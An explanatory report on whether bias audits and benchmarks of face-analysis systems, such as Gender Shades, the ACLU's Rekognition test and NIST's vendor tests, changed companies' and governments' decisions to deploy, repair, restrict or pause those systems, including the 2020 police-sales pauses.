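# When audit and benchmark findings change decisions to deploy AI systems

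## What does it mean for a test result to change a deployment decision?

Researchers, journalists, government laboratories and AI companies test AI systems for faults such as racial bias and, more recently, for the ability to help someone cause serious harm. Many publish the results hoping that someone will fix, restrict or stop using the system. A deployment decision is any decision to release, sell, buy, keep using, restrict or withdraw a system. Test results affect these decisions, but so do cost, law, public opinion and commercial plans.

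Similar test results can lead to different responses. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades (2018) found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies it named released more accurate versions within months. The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) borrowed its method. Reporters ran 1,130 photographs of politicians, all of which met the passport rules, through the British government's online photo checker. It rated 22% of the photographs of dark-skinned women as poor quality, against 9% for light-skinned men, and a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute independently reproduced the result. The Home Office, which runs the service, answered that its systems were improving. Five months later, according to Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to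 ‘biased’ biometric passport scanning software*, the Passport Office admitted that it had not installed a corrected version of the software that had been ready for about a year.

### Audits, benchmarks and vendor tests

An audit is a test of a particular system, often by outsiders, that looks for a specific failure or harm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that the auditor must be separate from the team that built the system, and that the audit must aim at accountability, meaning that somebody should be able to use it to reach a judgment with consequences. They call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation they audit and external if they have none. Internal auditors get access, but the client usually selects and pays them, and the findings often stay private. External auditors can publish freely but struggle to get data and risk retaliation.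 Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of 62 audits, counted only studies of systems in commercial or other public use, which is a useful restriction here because a hypothetical system has no deployment to change.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared basis for comparison. The paper also mentions an older use of the word, for running one program on several computers to decide which to buy. Today developers are the heaviest users. They run benchmarks throughout development because they give quick, cheap feedback, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes. A project can include both a benchmark and an audit, as when Buolamwini and Gebru assembled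 a benchmark of parliamentarians' photographs and then used it to audit three companies' products.

In a vendor test, companies submit their products to a common examiner. For face recognition, the main examiner is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government files. Developers who take part give NIST permission to publish their results, which removes the external auditor's problem of access. But they submit prototypes, which may never go on sale, so there is not always a product to withdraw after a bad score.

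### Who decides

Developers, buyers, regulators, legislatures and courts can each act on a test result. A developer can change a product or stop selling it. A buyer, such as a police force or a ministry, can refuse the product, switch it off or change its settings. Regulators can fine companies or order changes where the law allows, although Birhane and colleagues point out that some government auditors have no enforcement power. A legislature can ban or restrict a whole class of systems, including ones that nobody has tested. Courts rule only on the case before them, but litigation can be quick and decisive. Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove, a British non-profit legal group, with halting an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications.

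These bodies do not always act together. In the passport case, the Home Office's own research before launch found that people with very light or very dark skin had trouble getting a photograph accepted. Officials went ahead because "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy", according to a freedom-of-information response quoted in the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*. The outside supplier later corrected the software, but the buyer kept running the old version, so applicants did not benefit from the correction.

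### Three face analysis tasks and their errors

Gender classification labels the person in a single photograph as male or female. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for the person in an image, as when police compare a picture of a suspect with custody photographs.

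Gender classification and face recognition work differently. Developers build a gender classifier around the categories it has to produce. The recognition algorithms used for verification and identification have no categories or particular people built in. They convert each face into a list of numbers and compare two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it. Grother and colleagues complained that critics had widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. Both kinds of system can have similar faults, but testers have to measure them separately in each.

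A false positive is a match reported between images of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Which error is worse depends on the use. At a border gate, a false negative means the traveller has to try again, while a false positive lets an impostor through. In a search for visa fraud or for wanted people, a false positive can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

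Nearly all systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone. If pairs of strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than pairs in another, the first group will have more false positives. Grother and colleagues found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

Suppose a camera outside a station scans 50 people who are on a watchlist and 100,000 who are not, half of them from group A and half from group B. The chance that the system falsely matches a passer-by to anyone on the list is 1 in 10,000 in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B, which gives 5 false alerts in group A and 50 in group B. If the system also recognises 45 of the 50 people on the list, it produces 100 alerts, of which 55 are false.

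Suppose the operator now raises the threshold, so that both false-positive rates fall tenfold and the system recognises 40 of the 50 wanted people instead of 45.

| Invented example | False alerts, group A | False alerts, group B | Wanted people recognised | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 5 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Higher threshold | 0.5 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

(Half an alert means an average of one alert for every two crowds of this size.) About one alert in eight is now false, down from more than half, but five more wanted people walk past unnoticed. Far fewer people in either group are stopped by mistake, although group B's false alert rate is still ten times the other group's. With a real algorithm, the two rates may not fall by the same proportion, and one group may account for more of the extra misses. The number of false alerts in each group also depends on the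 make-up of the crowd. If group B made up only a tenth of the passers-by, the original threshold would produce 10 false alerts in group B and 9 among everyone else.

The operator must therefore judge whether a higher threshold is worth the lost matches, as British police had to when tests of their own database search found bias. Raising the threshold is not an option in some investigations, where operators set it to zero so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. A human reviewer then picks among them, so the outcome depends on how well the reviewer compares faces and not on differences in the algorithm's false-positive rate. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often compare faces poorly.

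### Six outcomes

A finding can lead to any of the following:

- Repair: the developer or operator changes the system so that the fault shrinks, for example by retraining it or raising a threshold.
- Restriction: the system stays in use, but for fewer purposes, by fewer people or under new conditions.
- Pause: a company or public body declares a stop to sales or use, with or without an end date. Another word for this is moratorium.
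- Withdrawal: the owner takes the system away for good. Datasets can go the same way; Birhane and colleagues mention one of celebrity faces that Microsoft discontinued after a Financial Times investigation.
- A change in procurement: a public body alters how it chooses and buys systems, perhaps by demanding test results or by dropping a supplier.
- No change: the system goes into use, or stays in use, as before.

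The list excludes press coverage and promises to review the matter. Birhane and colleagues count media attention as an impact, and it may well contribute to a later decision, but a heavily criticized system can stay in use. One finding can lead to several outcomes, one after another, and a pause or ban can lapse.

Some cases may fit more than one heading. In April 2025 the Home Office completed tests of seven algorithms that estimate a person's age from a photograph, a different task from the three above. It wanted the technology for asylum seekers who say they are under 18. The tests used more than 2.5 million images and finished before the department bought anything, according to *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, which drew on a leaked copy of the results. The best algorithm put the average 17-year-old at 18 or over. Its error rate for Sub-Saharan Africans was double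 that for other groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. The department awarded a contract anyway. It plans to start using the software in 2027, and only to supplement immigration officers' own judgment, according to EIN's *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*. The purchase looks like "no change", but if the test results led to the delay in the rollout or the narrow limits on use, the case belongs partly under pause or restriction.

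### Did the finding cause the outcome?

That kind of question is hard to settle because each case happens once and can't be rerun without the tests. People who evaluate public programmes have the same difficulty, and one method they use is process tracing. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* describes it as a way to examine a single case of change when there is nothing to compare it with. The investigator proposes a mechanism and looks for the traces it should have left. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, adds that this includes investigating other explanations. The cases that follow rely mostly on four checks.

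The simplest test is timing, since the decision has to come after the decision-maker learned of the finding. Evaluators call this a hoop test, because failing it rules out an explanation but passing it doesn't confirm one. For example, the corrected version of the passport software existed by February 2020, so the BBC's test that October cannot have prompted it, while a 2019 New Scientist report could have. Publication dates can mislead, because auditors sometimes show their results to a company privately first, and a fix may then appear before the study that caused it. Timing also misses slow effects; Birhane and colleagues observe that the influence of academic audits is rarely obvious on publication and emerges gradually. And a product update that comes three months after an audit may have been scheduled before the audit.

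If a company says it changed a product because of a particular study, that is direct evidence of the study's influence, and better evidence than timing. But companies and ministries choose which reasons to give. A firm may say it closed an unprofitable product on principle, or deny that critics influenced it because admitting this could help somebody sue. Internal documents from before the controversy are more reliable, but they seldom become public without a leak or a freedom-of-information request.

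A third check compares the tested system with similar systems that nobody tested. If all of them improved equally over the same period, the test probably did little. The formal version is difference-in-differences, one of the methods listed in the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), which subtracts the change in the untested group from the change in the tested one. This requires measurements of both groups before and after the test, and the earlier figure for the untested systems is often missing. Companies whose systems weren't tested read the same headlines and may fix their products too, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. Auditors tend to pick prominent targets that were already under pressure, which makes the effect look larger.

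A final check is whether something else changed at the time, such as a new law, a lawsuit, a protest or new management. Inaction can have other explanations too. Biometric Update mentions that the pandemic may have delayed the passport software. This check misses causes that left no public record, such as weak sales. It can also mislead an investigator into choosing between causes that worked together. Officials may leave a finding unused for two years until a scandal gives them a reason to act, then use the finding to decide which product to act against. The finding is then part of the cause, but neither the timing nor an official statement will show how large a part.

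### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers and governments now also test whether an AI model could give serious help with grave harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these dangerous-capability evaluations as measuring how much closer a model brings a particular kind of person to a particular harm, compared with the tools that person already has. The choice of task matters as much as it does in face recognition. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing the practical work. Unlike those who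 tested face recognition, developers of frontier models try to settle their response before they see the results. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a specific action, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release, if a test shows that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous ability. Several companies have published such promises in their "frontier safety frameworks". Face recognition had nothing comparable. In 2019 Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference between demographic groups was tolerable in any biometric system, so readers of their figures had to decide afterwards whether the differences were bad enough to act on.

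## Did naming companies in public make them fix their products?

Gender Shades is the best-documented case of companies fixing their products after an audit named them, because one of its two authors helped repeat the test 15 months later. All three companies' products had improved by then, but it is less clear that the publicity was the reason. IBM had started its fix before the auditors contacted it, and there was no earlier measurement of the two companies used for comparison.

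### What the auditors tested

Buolamwini found the problem as a graduate student, while building an art installation that tracked people's head movements. The commercial software it used did not work reliably on darker-skinned users, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. She then submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. In several cases they detected no face, and when they did detect one, they consistently misclassified her sex.

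Existing face benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of a US government face benchmark and 86.2% of a benchmark designed for gender classification. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

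In April and May 2017 the auditors ran the portraits through three commercial gender classification services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft and IBM had large shares of the market. The auditors included Megvii's service, Face++, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work best on people from the region where they were developed. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service mislabelled.

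| Error in 2017 (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Two of the services had error rates above 46% for women with the darkest skin type, close to the 50% that tossing a coin would give. A customer who saw only the last column would have had no reason to suspect this.

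The auditors found the same pattern when they analysed the 437 South African portraits separately. They did this because many of the African portraits had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have contributed to the errors. The South African portraits were comparable in quality to the European ones and included both lighter and darker faces. In this group, Microsoft's service misjudged the gender of 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible. Face shape, hairstyle or other signs of gender that were rare in the training data could also have misled the software.

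### Seven weeks' private notice

The auditors followed a procedure that closely resembles one from computer security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, set out the steps, and proposed "coordinated bias disclosure" as a name for this way of handling bias:

1. The auditors documented the fault, in the tests of spring 2017.
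2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper privately to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. This version left out the companies' names, so none of them could read a rival's results.
3. On 9 February 2018 the New York Times reported the findings and linked to a version of the paper that named all three. Buolamwini and Gebru presented it at a conference on 24 February.
4. Along with their findings, they published what the companies had done in the meantime. Buolamwini showed IBM's results for its updated service.

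Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several companies mattered. If auditors keep the names secret, the public can't put pressure on anyone. If they name only one company, it has no rival in the audit to fall behind. When three companies appear in the same table, one that does nothing risks looking worse than a competitor that has fixed its product.

### The retest

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini reran the same portraits through the three services. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in the next table is the difference between a service's highest and lowest group error rates.

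| | Days from private notice to new version | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) | Fall in overall error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Face++ | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 8.3 |

IBM was the quickest to release a new version but narrowed its gap the least, and that version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. At every company, error fell or held steady for all groups.

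The retest also covered two companies that Gender Shades had not examined. Amazon's service misjudged 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a small private company, misjudged 22.5%. Neither misjudged any lighter-skinned men. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in August 2018 was roughly the same as those of IBM and Face++ before the audit.

### How much of the improvement was due to the audit?

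IBM began its repair too early for the auditors' private notice to have prompted it. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that the company had been working on its new model for "roughly eight to nine months". It therefore started in May or June 2017, half a year before the auditors wrote to IBM. Puri said IBM had used the model to address Buolamwini's questions, including her benchmark, but that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". IBM may have heard of her earlier work, which began as a master's thesis in 2016. On Puri's account, the audit influenced how IBM checked the new model, and perhaps when IBM released it, but was not why IBM built it.

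The evidence is better for Microsoft. When newspapers named it, the company said it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, according to the New York Times story excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*. It could have taken those steps in the seven weeks since the private notice, or earlier. In June, Microsoft announced an update that addressed "recent concerns" about accuracy across skin tones, and the announcement linked to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had collected new training data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, as one would to fix the fault the auditors had found. Microsoft also had an advantage over the other companies because Gebru had joined its research laboratory by the time the paper came out.

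Megvii released its new version of Face++ a day after Microsoft released its own. A day is too short for one company to copy the other, so either both were working on the same problem or the dates are a coincidence. Megvii made little public comment in English, and Raji and Buolamwini did not look at Chinese media, so the timing is the only evidence available on why Megvii updated Face++.

All three companies received both the private notice and the publicity, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. IBM's replacement was nearly ready when the New York Times named the company, so the article can't have caused IBM to build it, though knowing that an article was coming may have sped up the work. To learn whether a private letter would have been enough, the auditors would have needed to send one to a company that was never going to be named.

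Amazon and Kairos are an incomplete comparison because nobody had tested them in 2017, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast either company was improving. But the error rates allow a rough check. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 points, the smallest drop among the three audited companies. To have improved as much over the same period, Amazon would have had to start at 49%, about as bad as guessing, and Kairos at 40%. None of the audited companies started above 35%, so they probably did improve more than Amazon and Kairos.

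This comparison doesn't show that the audit caused the fixes, because the companies differed in other ways. The auditors chose Microsoft, IBM and Face++ partly for their prominence. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because of its sales to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the Gender Shades findings. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit. It later said that the research had inspired a new algorithm, released in October 2018, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

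Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and hardly at all for lighter-skinned men, but this pattern is weak evidence that the audit influenced the companies. The services had made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men to begin with, so any general improvement in the software would have shown up mainly among the people it had been misclassifying. Microsoft's description of its new training data is better evidence, because it shows what the engineers were trying to improve.

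### Did the repairs work outside the test?

Companies can raise a benchmark score without improving the product much, by tuning the product to the kind of image in the benchmark. The auditors made such tuning harder by not releasing their portraits between the two tests, but their paper explained how to assemble an equivalent set from public websites, and IBM made its own version. Official portraits are also easy to analyze because the subject is cooperative, the lighting is steady and the face is neutral or smiling. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs. The retest used the same portraits as the first test, so it could not show whether the gains carried over to different portraits. Raji and Buolamwini said testing that would require a second balanced benchmark.

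Outsiders can no longer repeat the original test. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains that the group has stopped sharing the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. The group offers the services' original outputs instead. Two of the three products are also gone. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023.

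An improved gender classifier is also weak evidence that the same company's software can identify people without bias. Buolamwini argued that developers train both kinds of system by similar methods, so both were likely to have similar faults, which was a good reason to test identification too. NIST's 2019 study, which found large differences between groups, came more than a year after the companies repaired their gender classifiers.

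To get better data, IBM built a large dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under licences allowing reuse. This caused a new problem, because those people could not have known that they were agreeing to have their faces used for face recognition research.

### IBM's 3.46% and the auditors' 16.97%

When Gender Shades came out, IBM promised to cut its error rate for darker-skinned women almost tenfold. IBM then reported an error rate of 3.46% in its own test, a tenth of the 34.7% that the auditors had measured in 2017. But Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% for the new version, about half the 2017 rate.

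The two used different scoring rules. IBM's software gives each answer a confidence score, and IBM counted only answers with a score above 99%. The auditors counted every answer, however unsure the software was. Suppose the software labels 100 women. It is highly confident about 60 of them and gets 2 wrong, and it is less confident about the other 40 and gets 15 wrong. By IBM's rule the error rate is 2 in 60, or 3.3%. By the auditors' rule it is 17 in 100. (These numbers are invented. IBM also used its own set of photographs, which may account for some of the real difference.)

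IBM's figure is useful to a customer who discards every answer with a confidence score below 99%, but misleading to one who uses whatever label the software returns. It also omits how often the software gives no usable answer, which matters even to the first customer. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If the new version behaved the same way, a 99% cut-off would discard far more of the darker-skinned women's photographs than anyone else's, and the bias would show up as missing answers instead of wrong ones. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of photographs answered for each group.

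The auditors' method had a similar but smaller gap. They left out photographs in which a service failed to detect a face, so a service that often missed darker faces would have appeared more accurate than it was.

### Amazon and the members of Congress

A second audit in 2018 tested identification, which is closer to what police do. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to build a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and search it for every member of Congress. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018), published on 26 July, reported that the software matched 28 of the 535 members to somebody else's arrest photograph. The test cost $12.33. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. About one in ten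 members of colour were falsely matched, compared with about one in 25 of the other members, although with only 28 errors the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The ACLU had left Rekognition's match threshold at the default of 80%. Amazon objected the same day. A spokesperson said 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals, and that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). By the next day, Amazon was recommending 99%. It said it had rerun the test on a larger dataset and misidentifications had dropped to zero. It also argued that police used the software almost exclusively to narrow down candidates for a human reviewer, in a post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when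 using facial recognition* (2018).

Amazon was right that the threshold matters, but the rerun searched for people who were not in the database, so it could measure false matches but not how many wanted people the police would miss at a 99% threshold. On such a test, a higher threshold can only improve the score.

The ACLU replied that it had used the product as Amazon supplied it. Customers were not asked what they wanted Rekognition for, and all of them got the same 80% default. Amazon's website also showed an 80% setting in an example of checking identity by face. The ACLU (2018) pointed to a June 2017 post by Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, that used an 85% setting for searching arrest photographs.

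Six months later, Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quoted a spokesperson for the sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, as saying "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The system returned the five closest faces whatever their scores, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group. The office set no threshold because it treated the results as leads, and investigators were not allowed to take enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. But the practice undercut Amazon's defence, because its known police customer did not use the setting Amazon had cited in response to the ACLU. Amazon had helped to design the sheriff's system, and it told Gizmodo that ignoring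 the 99% advice did not count as irresponsible use.

Amazon used the threshold argument again in January 2019, against Raji and Buolamwini's retest. AWS, its cloud-computing division, called their paper "misleading" in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon's main complaint was that the paper drew conclusions about face recognition from a test of gender classification, which is a separate tool. That was a fair point about what the retest could establish, but it didn't explain the 31.4% error rate for darker-skinned women. Amazon then said that police should use its 99% threshold when identifying people, but that setting is for face recognition, which the retest hadn't tested. It also complained that the test had not used its latest version, according to Biometric Update.

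The ACLU's test led several members of Congress, including some whom the software had mismatched, to write to Amazon. It also led Amazon to give firmer advice in later guidelines, which told police always to use a 99% confidence threshold for identification. Amazon would not say whether it checked what settings its customers used. The advice was therefore a weak restriction, which a police force could ignore without losing access. Amazon kept selling the software to police until June 2020, when it announced a pause during nationwide protests.

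## Why did three large companies stop selling face recognition to police in 2020?

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to stop, or not to begin, supplying face recognition to police. Two weeks earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, setting off protests across the United States. The protests best explain the timing. Audits of the companies' software had been public for up to 28 months without stopping sales, but they probably helped make face recognition the product the companies gave up when policing became a scandal. Of the three, only Amazon had much police business to lose, and it soon defined its pause more narrowly than its announcement had suggested.

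### What each company gave up

IBM was the first of the three to stop. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress with proposals on racial equality and police reform, and announced that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. The term "general purpose" did not rule out systems built for a particular customer, though the business news site Quartz took the announcement as a promise not to research, develop or sell face recognition to anyone. IBM would also keep supporting its existing clients, according to an Axios report quoted in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

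Amazon followed on Wednesday with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Amazon did not define "police", and it let organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children keep using the software.

On 11 June 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at a Washington Post online event that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He said it had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

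| | What the company promised to stop | What could continue | Police business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose face recognition to anyone | Support for existing clients | Small |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition, for one year | Use by groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims | Several law enforcement agencies |
| Microsoft | Future sales to US police departments, until a national law | Sales to other customers | No US police departments |

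Only Amazon's announcement was likely to take a tool away from many police officers right away, and Quartz expected it to have the largest immediate effect. Microsoft's promise could matter later by keeping a large and capable supplier out of the market.

### What they said about accuracy

Krishna came closest to citing the audits. In a letter reproduced in Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, he wrote that AI used in law enforcement needed testing "for bias", as the Law Society of Ireland's *IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec tech over bias concerns* (2020) noted, and that such tests should themselves be audited and reported. He did not say that IBM's own software had failed such a test, although auditors had twice found it biased. His main objection, which would hold even if the software never made a mistake, was to what customers might do with the technology. Meyer's *IBM pulls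 out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020) quotes him as writing that IBM would not condone its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

The only reason Amazon gave was that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" of regulation and might need a year to do so. It did not mention accuracy, bias, Floyd or the protests. Its reason was plausible, because Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal officers' use of face recognition and ban its use with body-worn cameras (Michigan Public, 2020). Two years later, Amazon told its shareholders that the pause was one of several steps it had taken over "potential misuse", in connection with discussions with researchers and civil society groups, among others. Amazon thus partly acknowledged that critics had some influence, but it did not say their measurements were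 right.

In remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times and Quartz, Smith talked about human rights and the need to "listen more, to learn more and most importantly to do more". He did not mention error rates. By then they were an awkward subject for Amazon but not for Microsoft, because Microsoft had largely fixed its gender classifier.

The absence of the audits from these statements is only weak evidence that the audits had no influence. Amazon had spent two years disputing them, and citing them in 2020 would have meant admitting that police had been using a product with a known fault. But the statements contain no direct evidence that the audits caused the decisions, whereas in 2018 Microsoft explicitly linked its software update to Gender Shades.

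### Why June 2020?

For about two years, Amazon resisted many kinds of pressure to stop selling face recognition to police. By the summer of 2018, a coalition of 70 civil rights, religious and community groups, hundreds of thousands of petitioners and some of its shareholders had asked it to stop selling the technology to governments, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog. Employees then publicly asked for the same thing. The ACLU published its test on members of Congress that July, and in 2019 a group of AI researchers called on Amazon to stop selling to police after the retest of Gender Shades. Amazon kept selling, and Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud division, was still defending police use in February 2020, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. On 27 May, two days after Floyd's death, shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and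 other surveillance products, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon reversed its position two weeks later.

The audits could have influenced Amazon's decision, because they came before it and Amazon certainly knew about them. But they had been around for two years, so they can't by themselves explain why Amazon changed its mind in that particular fortnight. The protests and the bill in Congress were new. Activists were also newly worried that police would use face recognition to make unjust arrests at demonstrations, as Reuters reported in *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year*. And once IBM had acted, the other two companies had to explain why they hadn't, which is the pressure between rivals that Raji and Buolamwini had described in 2019.

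One view is that the audits made these decisions more likely. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that Amazon's move, "as sudden as it appears, comes after years of pressure". The best argument for this view is that the companies gave up face recognition in particular, although protesters were angry about police violence more broadly. Amazon did not stop selling police its other cloud services. Face recognition stood out because the audits had linked it to race with figures that were easy to repeat. Journalists did repeat them, and both Reuters and Fortune (2020) mentioned earlier audits when they explained Amazon's decision. Still, critics also objected to face recognition on privacy and free speech grounds, so the companies might have dropped it in June 2020 even if every audit had found it accurate.

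The other view is that the companies were protecting their reputations while giving up little. Jameson Spivack, who studied police use of the technology at Georgetown University, told Quartz that the companies feared public dislike of it would lead to a ban and wanted "to get out in front of it". Calling for regulation also gave them a chance to help write it. In Washington state, a senator employed by Microsoft had written the face recognition law, and legislators in four other states had taken up similar bills, with some identical wording.

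The rest of the industry's behavior supports this second view. NIST had reported bias in many other developers' algorithms six months earlier, and protests against police were happening in the specialist suppliers' markets too. Yet the lesser-known firms that, according to Quartz, did much more business with US police did not stop selling when the big three did. Police contracts may be a large part of a specialist's business, and few members of the public know its name, whereas IBM and Microsoft were well known and police sales were a small part of their business. Evidence of bias and a national scandal therefore seem to have been enough to end sales only at companies that could easily do without them.

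This comparison cannot show whether fame or the audits made IBM, Microsoft and Amazon more likely to stop, because all three were both famous and repeatedly criticised by auditors. No internal documents have come out that would settle the matter. The most reasonable reading is that the audits contributed but would not have been enough without the protests, at least for Amazon. The question hardly matters for Microsoft, because it had no police sales to stop.

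### Amazon's pause since 2020

Maria De-Arteaga, a researcher in AI ethics, predicted to Quartz that within a year Amazon would answer critics by saying it followed existing regulations. But Congress passed no regulations, and Amazon did not resume sales. In May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely without explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The pause has now lasted more than six years, longer than Amazon first promised.

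Amazon's pause is also narrower than it sounded. The announcement of 10 June covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" for any purpose. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's contract terms and found no mention of a pause on 24 June. By 26 June the terms included one, but only for police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Amazon has said, correctly, that it never loosened these terms, but they were less restrictive than the announcement from the start.

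The difference mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported an entry in the Justice Department's public list of its AI systems. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a project called Tyr, which would customise Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos that it had lawfully obtained. The entry did not mention face recognition. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces, that nothing in the entry showed a breach of the pause, and that any suggestion that it had relaxed the pause was false.

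The technical part of this defence is sound. Computer Weekly explains that Rekognition has separate functions for labelling objects and detecting faces, and that each needs its own permission. The FBI could therefore search images for guns without comparing faces. But neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI could use the face functions too. When Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the pause applied to federal agencies, Amazon repeated that it applied to "police departments". There was reason to ask, because the FBI had reportedly tried out Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video in a pilot that began in 2018.

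The terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had in force in May 2026 still leave it open. One clause bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The clauses just before it set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties.
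- The agency must train its staff and publish a description of how it uses face recognition.
- Sustained surveillance of a particular person needs independent review, such as a warrant, except in emergencies.

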